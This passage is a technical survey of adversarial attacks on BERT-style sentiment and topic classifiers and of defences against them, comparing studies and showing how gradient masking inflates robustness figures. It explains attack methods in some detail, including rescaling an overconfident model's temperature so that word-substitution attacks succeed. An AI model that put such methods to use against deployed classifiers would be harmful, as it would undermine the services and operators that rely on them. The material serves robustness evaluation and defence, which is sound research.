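| 2 | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| 6 | 80% | impossible | impossible |
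| 10 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Strong guarantees therefore require hiding most of the text, which makes classification harder. If only "and" and "film" remain of "a warm and quietly funny film", no classifier can recover the opinion. With a tenth of the words visible, this bound can cover at most six changed words however long the text is, while TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review to fool undefended BERT. The bound is conservative because it assumes that every version with a visible changed word is misclassified, and a finer estimate can cover somewhat more changes.

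For SAFER, the overlap depends on the synonym sets. If the sets for "funny" and "amusing" each have ten words and share nine, replacing one word with the other can change the vote share by at most 10 percentage points, and three such replacements can change it by at most 27. If the attacker uses a word whose set has no words in common with the original word's set, the guarantee no longer holds.

Both methods estimate the vote shares from a sample of random versions, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Classifying one review takes many passes through the model. The random votes also make an attacker's search harder, which can make the classifier look more robust than it is.

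### What the defender must know about the attacker

| Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| A2T, MixADA, FADA, SemRoDe | An attack algorithm similar to the attacker's |
| AdpMixup | Altered texts from at least one known attack |
| ASCC, DNE | A synonym set that covers the attacker's replacements |
| Interval bounds, SAFER | The same, since the guarantee ends where the set does |
| RanMASK | A limit on how many words the attacker changes |
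| Embedding shifts such as FreeLB | No attack or synonym set, only a suitable perturbation size |

*Searching for an Effective Defender* calls it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, because attackers cannot be made to keep to a list. Its benchmark therefore gives no defence access to the attackers' synonym sets. The objection is strongest against SAFER and interval bounds, whose proofs cover only words in the set, whereas training on altered sentences may still help against replacements it never included. A defender could use a very large synonym set to cover more attacks, but every added word enlarges the region in which the classifier must give the same answer. A set as wide as TextFooler's would also include many words that readers reject as synonyms.

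## Measuring robustness without overstating it

A defence's score depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. Three studies ran TextFooler against undefended BERT on MR. Jin and colleagues measured 11.5% accuracy under attack, Wang and Lin 3.9%, and Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 21.0%. The gap between the lowest and highest results is larger than any gain that PGD, FreeLB or TAVAT gave BERT on MR in Wang and Lin's tests. A sound evaluation takes six steps.

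1. Fix what the attacker may do: the share of words it may change, the number of candidates per word, the minimum similarity to the original and the number of queries. Publish these limits with the results.
2. Tune the defence on development texts, then test on the whole test set or on a random sample of it.
3. Attack each trained model afresh. Don't reuse altered texts made against another model.
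4. Let the attack use whatever the defender knows about the defence.
5. Report clean accuracy beside accuracy under attack, on the same texts.
6. Repeat the training from several random seeds and report the spread.

### Limits on the attacker

*Searching for an Effective Defender*, the benchmark that introduced FreeLB++, sets these limits for every attack:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
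| Share of words changed | 30% | 10% |
| Words changed in an average text | 13 of 44 | 21 of 208 |
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Queries for an average text | 2,200 | 10,400 |

The benchmark's limits on the share of changed words and the length of candidate lists come from trial runs of five greedy attacks on undefended BERT. Longer candidate lists lowered accuracy under attack, but extending them beyond 50 words made little further difference. The benchmark sets the limit on changed words in the same way. The similarity threshold follows earlier work, and the query limit is 50 times the number of words in the text.

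The query limit hardly restricts a greedy attack. On IMDB, TextFooler used an average of 488 queries against undefended BERT and 1,026 against FreeLB++. The similarity threshold is a poor check on meaning, since Chiang and Lee found that antonyms lower the encoder's score no more than synonyms do. The limit on the share of changed words restricts the attacker directly, but the benchmark's limit is based on attacks on an undefended model. An attacker might still gain a good deal against a defended model by changing a few more words.

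FreeLB++'s 45.3% accuracy on IMDB applies only to an attacker who can change about 21 words in an average review, and it can't be used to calculate the accuracy at 40 words. Comparing datasets within the benchmark is also risky. The benchmark paper attributes the weaker results on IMDB to longer texts, but the attacker's word limit is also different on that dataset.

Using the same library's default settings doesn't make robustness results comparable across papers. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler with the defaults of TextAttack, a widely used attack library, as did Raina and colleagues, but their results on undefended BERT differed by 17 points. Neither paper explains the gap, which could come from the fine-tuning, the library version or the way they counted. The safest comparison is between a defended and an undefended model in the same study.

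### Sampling error and training runs

If a classifier keeps accuracy *a* on *n* randomly chosen texts, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 45% on 1,000 reviews, this is 3.1 points either way.

| Texts attacked | Margin at 45% | Margin at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 872 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
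| 1,821 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 25,000 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

Comparing two defences on the same texts needs a different calculation, because only the texts on which their results differ affect the comparison. If, out of *n* texts, *b* are classified correctly under attack only with the first defence and *c* only with the second, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is roughly 1.96√(*b* + *c*)/*n*. For example, if one defence gets 450 of 1,000 reviews right under attack and another gets 420, the first leads by 3 points. That lead is probably real if their results differ on 90 reviews, which gives a margin of 1.9 points, but it may be chance if they differ on 330, which gives a margin of 3.6 points.

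*Searching for an Effective Defender* measures clean accuracy on the whole test set but attacks only 1,000 texts. On IMDB, FreeLB++ has 45.3% accuracy under attack and the attack success rate is 51.0%, so clean accuracy on the attacked sample is about 92.4%, compared with 93.2% on the full set. This difference of about 0.8 points is harmless here, but it is as large as many of the clean-accuracy changes that papers discuss.

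These margins don't include the variation between training runs, which can be much larger. Raina and colleagues tested one setting of an adversarial training method from image research and measured 54.0% accuracy under DeepWordBug, with a standard deviation of 26.2 points between runs. A single run could easily have made the defence look weak or excellent.

### Attacking the defence that is actually there

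Repeating an experiment can't reveal a mistake that affects every run in the same way. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a handwritten-digit classifier that kept 32.5% accuracy under PGD. Rounding the images to 16 grey levels before classification raised this to 46.6%, and the gain stayed between 14.1 and 14.6 points over five random starts of the attack. But they had generated the attack images against the classifier without the rounding. An attacker who knew about the rounding would look for changes that survive it, so the true gain may be much smaller. Hummel and colleagues present the gain only as an illustration.

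An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Text defences need to be tested against such attacks. For instance, the BERT model that Si and colleagues retrained resisted most of an old set of altered reviews but failed almost completely under a fresh attack.

A test that doesn't search for effective edits is weaker still. Hummel and colleagues also made fixed edits to a few spam messages, such as changing "network" to "netw0rk", inserting extra spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. None of the edits made their DistilBERT classifier accept a spam message. They are careful not to call this an attack, and it is little evidence of how the classifier would perform against an algorithm that chooses edits based on the classifier's output.

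### Votes that hide the search signal

SAFER and RanMASK classify random versions of a text and can combine the results by averaging the scores or by counting one vote per version. *Searching for an Effective Defender* tried both ways of combining them on AG News, with 100 versions of each text.

| Defence | Under TextFooler, averaged scores | Under TextFooler, votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | (not applicable) |
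| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

The underlying classifier and its clean accuracy are the same in each row. Voting makes a large difference because TextFooler relies on small changes in the output to decide which substitutions to keep. In the six-word review, it kept "comical" only because the positive probability fell. If all 100 random versions are still classified as positive after that substitution, the vote stays at 100 to 0, and the attack discards a change that would have helped.

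The effect is clearest for RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden. It is barely better than no defence when it averages scores, but it appears to be among the strongest defences when it uses votes. Hiding 90% of the words makes the random versions differ more, so the votes are less unanimous and the attacker can still learn something from them. The gain from voting is therefore smaller.

Voting protects against an attacker who sees only the votes and uses an attack built for scores. The 78.6% figure doesn't show that this share of texts has no harmful version, because anyone with the model's weights could search using the averaged scores and then try the result on the voting classifier. The benchmark didn't run that test, so some of the gain may be real, but it recommends using averaged scores to show that a defence works.

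### Extreme confidence

A single classifier can hide the signal too, simply by being too sure of itself. The softmax function can divide the scores by a temperature *T*:

$$P(c \mid x;T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Here *l* with a subscript is a label's score, and the temperature *T* is 1 in ordinary softmax. Lowering the temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and raising it brings them closer together. Neither changes which label has the highest score, so temperature can't change a prediction.

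It can stop an attack from working, however. The table applies a temperature of 0.01 to the example review.

| Version of the review | Gap between scores | Positive probability, *T* = 1 | Positive probability, *T* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 | 0.94 | 1 |
| "funny" deleted | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| "comical" for "funny" | 0.94 | 0.72 | 1 − 10⁻⁴¹ |
| "tepid" and "comical" | −0.80 | 0.31 | 0 |

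Neural networks usually store numbers with about seven significant digits, so the first three probabilities in the last column round to exactly 1. The attack therefore can't detect that "funny" matters, and it will find the combined effect of "tepid" and "comical" only if it happens to try both.

Raina and colleagues did this to normally trained DeBERTa classifiers on MR. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, although the classifiers still gave every text the same label as before. They also compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each text with and without the extreme confidence. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order. With two labels, a larger gap between their scores always gives a larger probability, so exact arithmetic would leave the order unchanged. Rounding is therefore probably the main cause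 of the difference.

Very low confidence had a similar but weaker effect. With a temperature so high that the average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy rose to 21.0% under TextFooler and 32.2% under DeepWordBug.

A defence can make a model extremely confident by accident. Raina and colleagues traced one case to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient of the model's weights to a fixed length at every update. (PGD's normalised steps instead rescale the gradient of the embedding shift.) Normalising the weight gradient gives a batch that the model already classifies almost perfectly as much influence as a difficult one, which probably keeps pushing the class scores apart. Even ordinary training with this normalisation gave an average confidence of 99.96% and seemed to make the model far more robust.

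### Rescaling the temperature before the attack

The remedy is to attack a copy of the model with better-calibrated probabilities. The attacker sets the copy's temperature to minimise the average loss on some clean labelled texts, runs the attack on the copy, and submits the altered texts to the original model. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two models always predict the same label. The results below are for DeBERTa on MR.

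| Training | Average confidence on clean text | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, low temperature at test time | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

FreeLB and PGD without gradient normalisation both keep their small gains after rescaling. Extreme confidence is therefore an objection only to particular implementations of embedding-space training.

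Fitting the temperature on clean texts failed for the model with very low confidence, whose average confidence stayed at almost exactly 50%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug succeeded most often on validation texts. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%. The direct search takes much longer because it repeats the attack at every temperature it tries. Against an online service, it would also send many similar queries, which the operator might notice.

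Testing a model on texts altered to fool an undefended classifier is a poor substitute for attacking the model itself with rescaling. One overconfident model kept 52.5% accuracy on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the undefended classifier, but only 18.4% under a new attack with rescaling.

Rescaling requires the scores, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. In the example, the rounded positive probability doesn't help, but the gap between the scores can still be computed from the negative one, 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If a service returns only two decimal places, the gap can't be recovered from either probability. This rounding gives the operator some protection against score-based attacks, but none against someone who has a copy of the model.

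### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also proposed temperature as a defence, this time during training. If the loss uses scores divided by 10, the model must produce a gap of 28 between the scores to reach the probability that a gap of 2.8 would give without the division. If the scores are not divided at test time, a gap of 28 gives a probability that rounds to 1. Training at a high temperature therefore creates the same extreme confidence, and a gain in robustness is real only if it remains after the scores are rescaled.

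On MR, DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 200 had 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler. After rescaling, its accuracy under attack was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at a temperature of 1, so about four-fifths of the apparent gain disappeared. Clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

The remaining 8 points are less certain than they look, because three runs with a standard deviation of 4.6 points leave the average uncertain by about 11 points either way. Better evidence of a gain is that accuracy also rose under three other attacks, and when Raina and colleagues added the high temperature to PGD. But on AG News, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. Raina and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between scores make the label harder to change. This can't be the whole explanation, since a low temperature at test time also widens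 every gap but adds no robustness.

Wang and Lin took up the method with a training temperature of 10 and reported much larger gains. They also introduced a variant that adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The results for BERT on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 were as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
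|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% |
| Fixed temperature | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% |
| Variable temperature | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% |

Wang and Lin used TextAttack's default attacks and do not report rescaling the model's scores first. They cite Raina and colleagues' warning but argue that high-temperature training counteracts the problem by softening the model's predictions. This softening lasts only while the temperature is applied. They describe the temperature as part of training, so the attacked model presumably used raw scores, which would make it more confident.

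The two papers overlap on one case, BERT trained at a temperature of 10 and attacked with TextFooler on MR. Wang and Lin report a rise from 3.9% to 35.3%, a gain of 31 points. With rescaling, Raina and colleagues report a rise from 21.0% to 25.9%, a gain of 5. The different starting points rule out an exact comparison, and the training may have differed in other ways. Still, most of the 31-point gain probably arose because the attack lacked useful feedback from the model. If 5 points were also the real gain on SST-2, BERT would keep about 12% accuracy there instead of 41.63%, close to the 10.7% that TAVAT reached in the same tests.

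The query counts support the same conclusion. TextBugger used an average of 96 queries per SST-2 sentence against BERT trained at the fixed temperature, which kept 50.9% accuracy. It used only 48 against DeBERTa trained with label smoothing, a method that softens the training labels, although that model kept slightly higher accuracy, 54.5%. When an attack makes no progress, it keeps few of its changes, so the text stays close to the original and more candidates pass the similarity filter. This would explain the extra queries, though the two models also differ in other respects.

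With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so the variable temperature *T* always stays between 10 and 10.35. It beats the fixed temperature by 1.64 points, or 30 sentences, which is within the sampling margin for two separate samples, and Wang and Lin do not report the spread over seeds. However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the variable temperature also did better under TextFooler in all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets. An attack that ignores the defence cannot show whether the variable temperature makes the model more robust or just hides the signal a little better.

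The 41.63% and 43.27% figures are therefore best read as upper limits and don't justify ranking high-temperature training above embedding-space methods. Anyone with the trained models could check this by fitting a single temperature on clean validation sentences and rerunning the same attacks.

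## What defences gain and cost under the same attacks

Three studies have compared embedding-space training with other defences on BERT sentiment classifiers, and their results conflict. In the first, a form of embedding-space training was the strongest defence on IMDB. In the second, embedding-space training made BERT easier to fool on IMDB, on average, than ordinary training did. In the third, it helped a little on single sentences, but label smoothing, which takes almost no extra computation, did as well or better. In all three, embedding-space training reduced clean accuracy little or not at all.

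### Large gains on long reviews

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Zongyi Li and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB with eleven defences and attacked 1,000 reviews, changing at most 10% of the words in each. Two of the defences, SAFER and RanMASK, averaged their scores over 16 random versions of each review.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
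|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Altered sentences added | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 91.9% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
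| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT raised accuracy under TextFooler by 16 to 19 points and clean accuracy by about a point. FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler by 35 points. Li and colleagues claim that FreeLB++ beats every other method by a large margin under all three attacks, but under BERT-Attack it leads SAFER by only 14 reviews in 1,000. However, SAFER needs 16 passes through the model for each review, compared with one for FreeLB++.

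ASCC does much worse here than in the tests by Dong and colleagues, where BERT with ASCC kept 70.2% accuracy under a genetic attack that used the defender's own synonyms. Li and colleagues gave the defenders synonyms from ordinary word vectors and the attackers synonyms from the adjusted ones. When they let the defenders use the attackers' synonyms on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. Even before this change, for words in both sets, 73% of the defender's synonyms were also on the attacker's list. The paper doesn't report how many of the attacker's synonyms were on the defender's list, which is the figure a defender needs.

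The ranking also depends on the dataset. On AG News, when TextFooler could change up to 30% of the words, PGD raised accuracy under attack from 19.1% to 24.8%, FreeLB to 31.6%, and adding altered sentences to the training data to 38.6%. FreeLB++ raised it to 51.5%. Under BERT-Attack, however, accuracy with FreeLB++ was 41.8%, slightly lower than the 43.9% with FreeLB.

### Opposite effects under different attacks

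Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB and MR with PGD and with a consistency loss, using three steps and a radius of 0.003. They compared these with training on sentences altered by A2T, by A2T with a masked language model, and by BERT-Attack. They also tried two ways of adding text without any attack. One was back-translation, which paraphrases a review by translating it into another language and back. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates on IMDB. PSO is the particle-swarm attack.

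| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 80.6% | 59.5% | 68.8% | 46.4% | 63.8% |
| PGD | 93.80% | 94.7% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Consistency loss | 93.24% | 91.5% | 56.9% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| A2T | 92.59% | 86.5% | 51.1% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 59.5% |
| A2T, masked language model | 92.70% | 65.3% | 43.7% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 49.2% |
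| BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 72.8% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 30.2% | 52.6% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 45.9% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% |

PGD has the best clean accuracy, but attacks succeed against it 2.4 points more often on average than against ordinary training. It made A2T and BAE less successful, by 16.5 and 7.8 points, so testing only against A2T would have made PGD look like a good defence. However, it made TextFooler and PSO more successful, by 14.1 and 19.8 points.

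Altinisik and colleagues define the success rate as successful attacks divided by the number of samples. The samples can't be all the texts, because TextFooler's success rate against PGD on MR is 87.8%, while the model labels only 86.59% of the unaltered texts correctly. If the samples are only the texts the model initially labels correctly, PGD lowered BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 18.1% to 5.0%. Li and colleagues found that it rose from 10.3% to 26.0% with the same method, model, dataset and attack.

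On MR, PGD training again raised TextFooler's success rate, from 82.1% to 87.8%, and lowered A2T's, from 33.8% to 20.9%. The success rates of BAE and PSO changed by less than a percentage point. PGD training reduced A2T's success rate more than training on sentences generated by A2T, which reduced it to 27.6%.

Two things could explain why PGD training weakens A2T most. A2T's strict filters allow only close synonyms, and a model trained on small shifts should be most robust to small changes. A2T also ranks words by the gradient at their embeddings. PGD training tends to shrink that gradient, so the ranking may have become less useful without the model becoming more robust. Running A2T with its usual filters but ranking words by deletion would separate the two explanations.

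PGD was more robust than the consistency loss on average, by 5.2 points on IMDB and 1.0 on MR, as Altinisik and colleagues had predicted from their one-weight model. On IMDB, though, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against PGD than against the consistency loss. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that the consistency loss does worse because sentiment labels are noisy, since many opinions are neither wholly positive nor wholly negative. In their simulation, however, noisy data had favoured the consistency loss.

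Back-translation was the best method on IMDB, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues think this is because long reviews give more varied paraphrases. On MR, back-translation averaged 56.5%, about the same as the 56.1% for training on A2T's sentences. Training on A2T's sentences cut A2T's own success rate on IMDB by 8.4 points and lowered clean accuracy, whereas Yoo and Qi reported a 30-point cut and a rise in clean accuracy.

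To explain PGD's better clean accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to one part of speech. They retrained BERT to tag parts of speech, took the neurons most associated with each tag, and counted how many of the words that most activated them had that tag. For adjectives, the share rose from 2 of 15 with ordinary training to 6 of 10 with PGD, but for past-tense verbs it fell from 5 of 5 to none of 5. They read this as a sign that PGD produces more specialised neurons. The counts are too small to show much, and a tagging model may differ from a sentiment model.

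### Small gains on single sentences

Wang and Lin attacked all 1,821 sentences in the SST-2 test set with the TextAttack library's default settings. Later in 2025, they and four co-authors retested most of the defences with the same attacks and sentences for *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*.

| BERT on SST-2 | Clean, first study | TextFooler, first study | Clean, second study | TextFooler, second study |
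|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54% | 6.59% | 92.09% | 6.32% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 91.21% | 12.63% |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 92.15% | 10.76% |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 90.50% | 12.19% |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | (not tested) | (not tested) |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 91.32% | 18.07% |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 91.76% | 4.12% |

In both studies, embedding-space training left BERT misclassifying at least 87% of the sentences under attack. Clean accuracy rose 1.1 points with both PGD and TAVAT in the first study, but fell 0.9 points with PGD and 1.6 with TAVAT in the second. A change of about a point in a single SST-2 experiment is therefore weak evidence of a real gain or loss in accuracy.

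The TextBugger attack was less effective. In the first study, BERT with ordinary training kept 28.1% accuracy under TextBugger. The three embedding methods raised this to between 31.8% and 34.3%, and label smoothing raised it to 39.2%.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains the model to be less than certain. With *C* labels and a smoothing weight *a*, it replaces the target *y*, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, with

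$$\tilde y = (1-a)\,y + \frac{a}{C}$$

With two labels and *a* = 0.1, the target for a positive review is 0.95 instead of 1. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, and widening it further raises the loss. At *a* = 0.5, the largest value Wang and Lin tried, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1.

*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) reported that label smoothing makes BERT significantly more robust to several popular attacks and reduces overconfident errors on altered texts. The adversarial version picks the worst permitted target for each text. With two labels, it gives weight *a* to the label with the lower predicted probability, so at *a* = 0.1 a correctly classified positive review has a target of 0.9 for the positive label.

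The figures for label smoothing are easier to believe than those for high-temperature training. A smoothed model gives probabilities like 0.95 that still move when an attacker changes a word, so they can still guide the attack, though nobody rescaled the scores to confirm this. The method's lead over embedding perturbations also varies between tests. On SST-2 in the second study, adversarial label smoothing scored 22.2% under PWWS and PGD scored 22.3%. On CR, a set of customer reviews, PGD scored 14.6% under TextFooler and adversarial label smoothing 10.1%.

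### Flooding-X and a defence without perturbations

Flooding stops the training loss from falling to zero. It replaces the loss *L* with

$$|L-b|+b$$

where *b* is the flood level. If *b* is 0.05 and the loss has fallen to 0.03, the formula gives 0.07, and the next update pushes the ordinary loss back up. Flooding-X, a 2022 version designed as a defence, did better than all three embedding methods under TextFooler in Wang and Lin's SST-2 test with BERT. In the second study it did worse than ordinary training. Wang and Lin themselves write that it consistently underperforms, which their RoBERTa and DeBERTa results on SST-2 support and their BERT result does not.

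Zhu and Rao (2023) found in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* that flooding reduces robust overfitting when combined with adversarial training. Both 2025 papers cite them for the view that flooding doesn't work as a defence on its own.

The second study's own method, PURE, does much better than any of these. It takes the final vectors *X* of all the tokens in a text, finds the direction *v*₁ in which they are largest overall, and removes it:

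$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

The defence removes one direction from the token vectors, then combines them into one vector using an attention step without trainable weights. With it, BERT kept 30.4% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler and 90.9% on ordinary text. The direction comes from a randomised calculation, and with an exact one accuracy under attack was 24.5%. The paper treats the difference as extra robustness, but it may partly come from noise in the model's answers that misleads the attack's search, as with other randomised defences. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew about the defence could look for changes that avoid the removed direction. No one has tried this, so 30.4% is an upper limit.

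### Why the results disagree

Much of the gap between Li and colleagues' large gains and Wang and Lin's small ones probably comes from limits on how many words an attack may change. Li and colleagues capped the share of words, while TextFooler's default settings have no such cap. Suppose an attack needs 15 substitutions to fool ordinary BERT on a 200-word review and 25 to fool a defended model. A 20-word limit would make the defence look decisive, because the attack would fool only ordinary BERT. Without a limit, the attack would fool both models and the defence would appear to have no effect.

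Some evidence suggests that embedding-space training makes attacks use more queries even where it hardly lowers their success rate. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, Wang and Lin's TAVAT raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 2.3% to 8.7%, but the average number of queries rose from 124 to 229. Failed attacks use more queries than successful ones, but the extra failures probably do not explain the whole rise. To do so, each would have had to use over a thousand more queries, which is about as many as TextFooler needed in total for an IMDB review several times as long.

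Large gains also occur without a word limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. In the second study, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 25.3% to 46.9% on SUBJ, a dataset for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. With the same attack settings, it raised accuracy by 11 points on CR and by 6 on both SST-2 and MR. Perhaps more of the words in a SUBJ sentence indicate its label, so an attacker has to change more of them.

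The number of steps matters too. Wang and Lin took five steps of 0.03 from a random start of size 0.05. If the start is scaled as in FreeLB, the shift can't exceed 0.2, so their radius of 1 has no effect and what they call FreeLB is FreeLB++ with five steps. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, five steps gave the best clean accuracy, while robustness kept improving up to 30 steps. Based on those tests, one would expect roughly a small gain in robustness and a slight gain in clean accuracy from five steps.

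A small radius could explain why PGD didn't help in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, but not why TextFooler's success rate rose by 14 points. They say they limited the length of the shift to 0.003, about 1/140 of the typical distance between neighbouring tokens in BERT-tiny. Training on such a shift is almost the same as training on each review twice. However, the algorithm they describe clips the shift to within ±ε. If this limit applies to each number in the shift separately, the shift for a review of 256 word pieces could have a length of 1.3, more than six times Wang and Lin's maximum. Their code would show which limit they used. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs, so chance may have contributed.

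A larger radius usually helps against word swaps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that score text, such as those that rank search results, but it was typically weaker with PGD than with training on swapped words.

Text length explains less of the variation in robustness gains than it appears to. Li and colleagues found large gains on long reviews, and Wang and Lin found small gains on single sentences, but Altinisik and colleagues found that PGD training reduced robustness to TextFooler on both.

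Model size is probably not the cause. Altinisik and colleagues mention "BERT-small" in their limitations, but their undefended model is 1.4 points more accurate on IMDB than Li and colleagues' BERT, so it was probably the base version. Size also made little difference to undefended models in the second 2025 study, where BERT-large kept 8.8% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler and BERT-base kept 6.3%. The choice of encoder matters more. In Wang and Lin's MR tests, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 8.9 points, but lowered RoBERTa's by 0.5 and DeBERTa's by 4.6. They used the same step size for all three, although a shift of a given length may reach a synonym's embedding in one model and fall far short in another.

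The studies also tuned their defences differently, in ways that favoured each study's better performers. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on development data and chose FreeLB++'s step counts after studying the effect of step count. Wang and Lin used library defaults for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT but searched five smoothing weights for label smoothing.

The word limit and the number of steps together explain much of the difference between the first and third studies' results. An easy, direct test would be to run the same attack on the same trained models with and without the 10% limit. None of the three papers does this.

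### Training time

Altinisik and colleagues timed four epochs of training.

| Training | IMDB, minutes | MR, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0 | 38.2 |
| PGD | 158.2 | 69.0 |
| Consistency loss | 163.4 | 64.2 |
| Back-translation | 210.5 | 66.0 |
| A2T | 1,600.5 | 448.5 |
| A2T, masked language model | 1,494.3 | 504.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,495.2 | 461.5 |

PGD took about twice as long as ordinary training, although the paper's text gives 1.5 times. Even twice is less than expected, because three PGD steps plus a pass each for the original and shifted texts make five passes instead of one. Fixed overheads probably lower the ratio, since ordinary training on MR took half as long as on IMDB, even though MR has a third as many texts and each is about a tenth as long.

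The time for A2T is plausible, since altering each review takes about six seconds. If Altinisik and colleagues followed Yoo and Qi in altering 20% of the 25,000 training reviews in each of three rounds, the attacks alone took about 1,500 minutes. Back-translation takes far less time because it generates its paraphrases once, before training starts.

The two 2025 studies report training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. Both used the same type of graphics card and five steps for PGD and FreeLB.

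| Method | RoBERTa, SST-2 (first study) | RoBERTa, MRPC (first study) | BERT, MRPC (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Five-step PGD needs six passes, so a training-time multiple of 6.3 is about right, 10.2 is too high and 3.3 is too low. FreeLB needs five passes but took less than 3.2 times as long in every case. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base are too similar in size to explain a threefold difference for PGD on the same dataset, so the multiples depend heavily on the code. Timing a few hundred batches is a more reliable way to plan a training run than using a published figure.

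None of these methods slows the classifier down once it is in use, but some others do. In the second study, for example, DNE tripled the time needed to classify a text. For a busy service, that extra time soon exceeds any time saved in training.

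## Whether robustness carries over to other attacks, datasets and models

A defender chooses the training reviews and the encoder but doesn't control which attack is used. In published tests, training against one kind of word swap usually gives some protection against other kinds, though the amount varies widely. It gives little protection against inserted text. Classifiers trained with PGD seem to stay more accurate on reviews from a new source than those trained on altered sentences, but the evidence comes mainly from one study.

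### Attacks that the training did not use

Yoo and Qi trained BERT on sentences generated by their A2T attack, then tested it against four other attacks. Of these four, only TextFooler uses the same word vectors as A2T. PSO, the particle-swarm attack, takes its replacements from HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. The table gives attack success rates before and after A2T training.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
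|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
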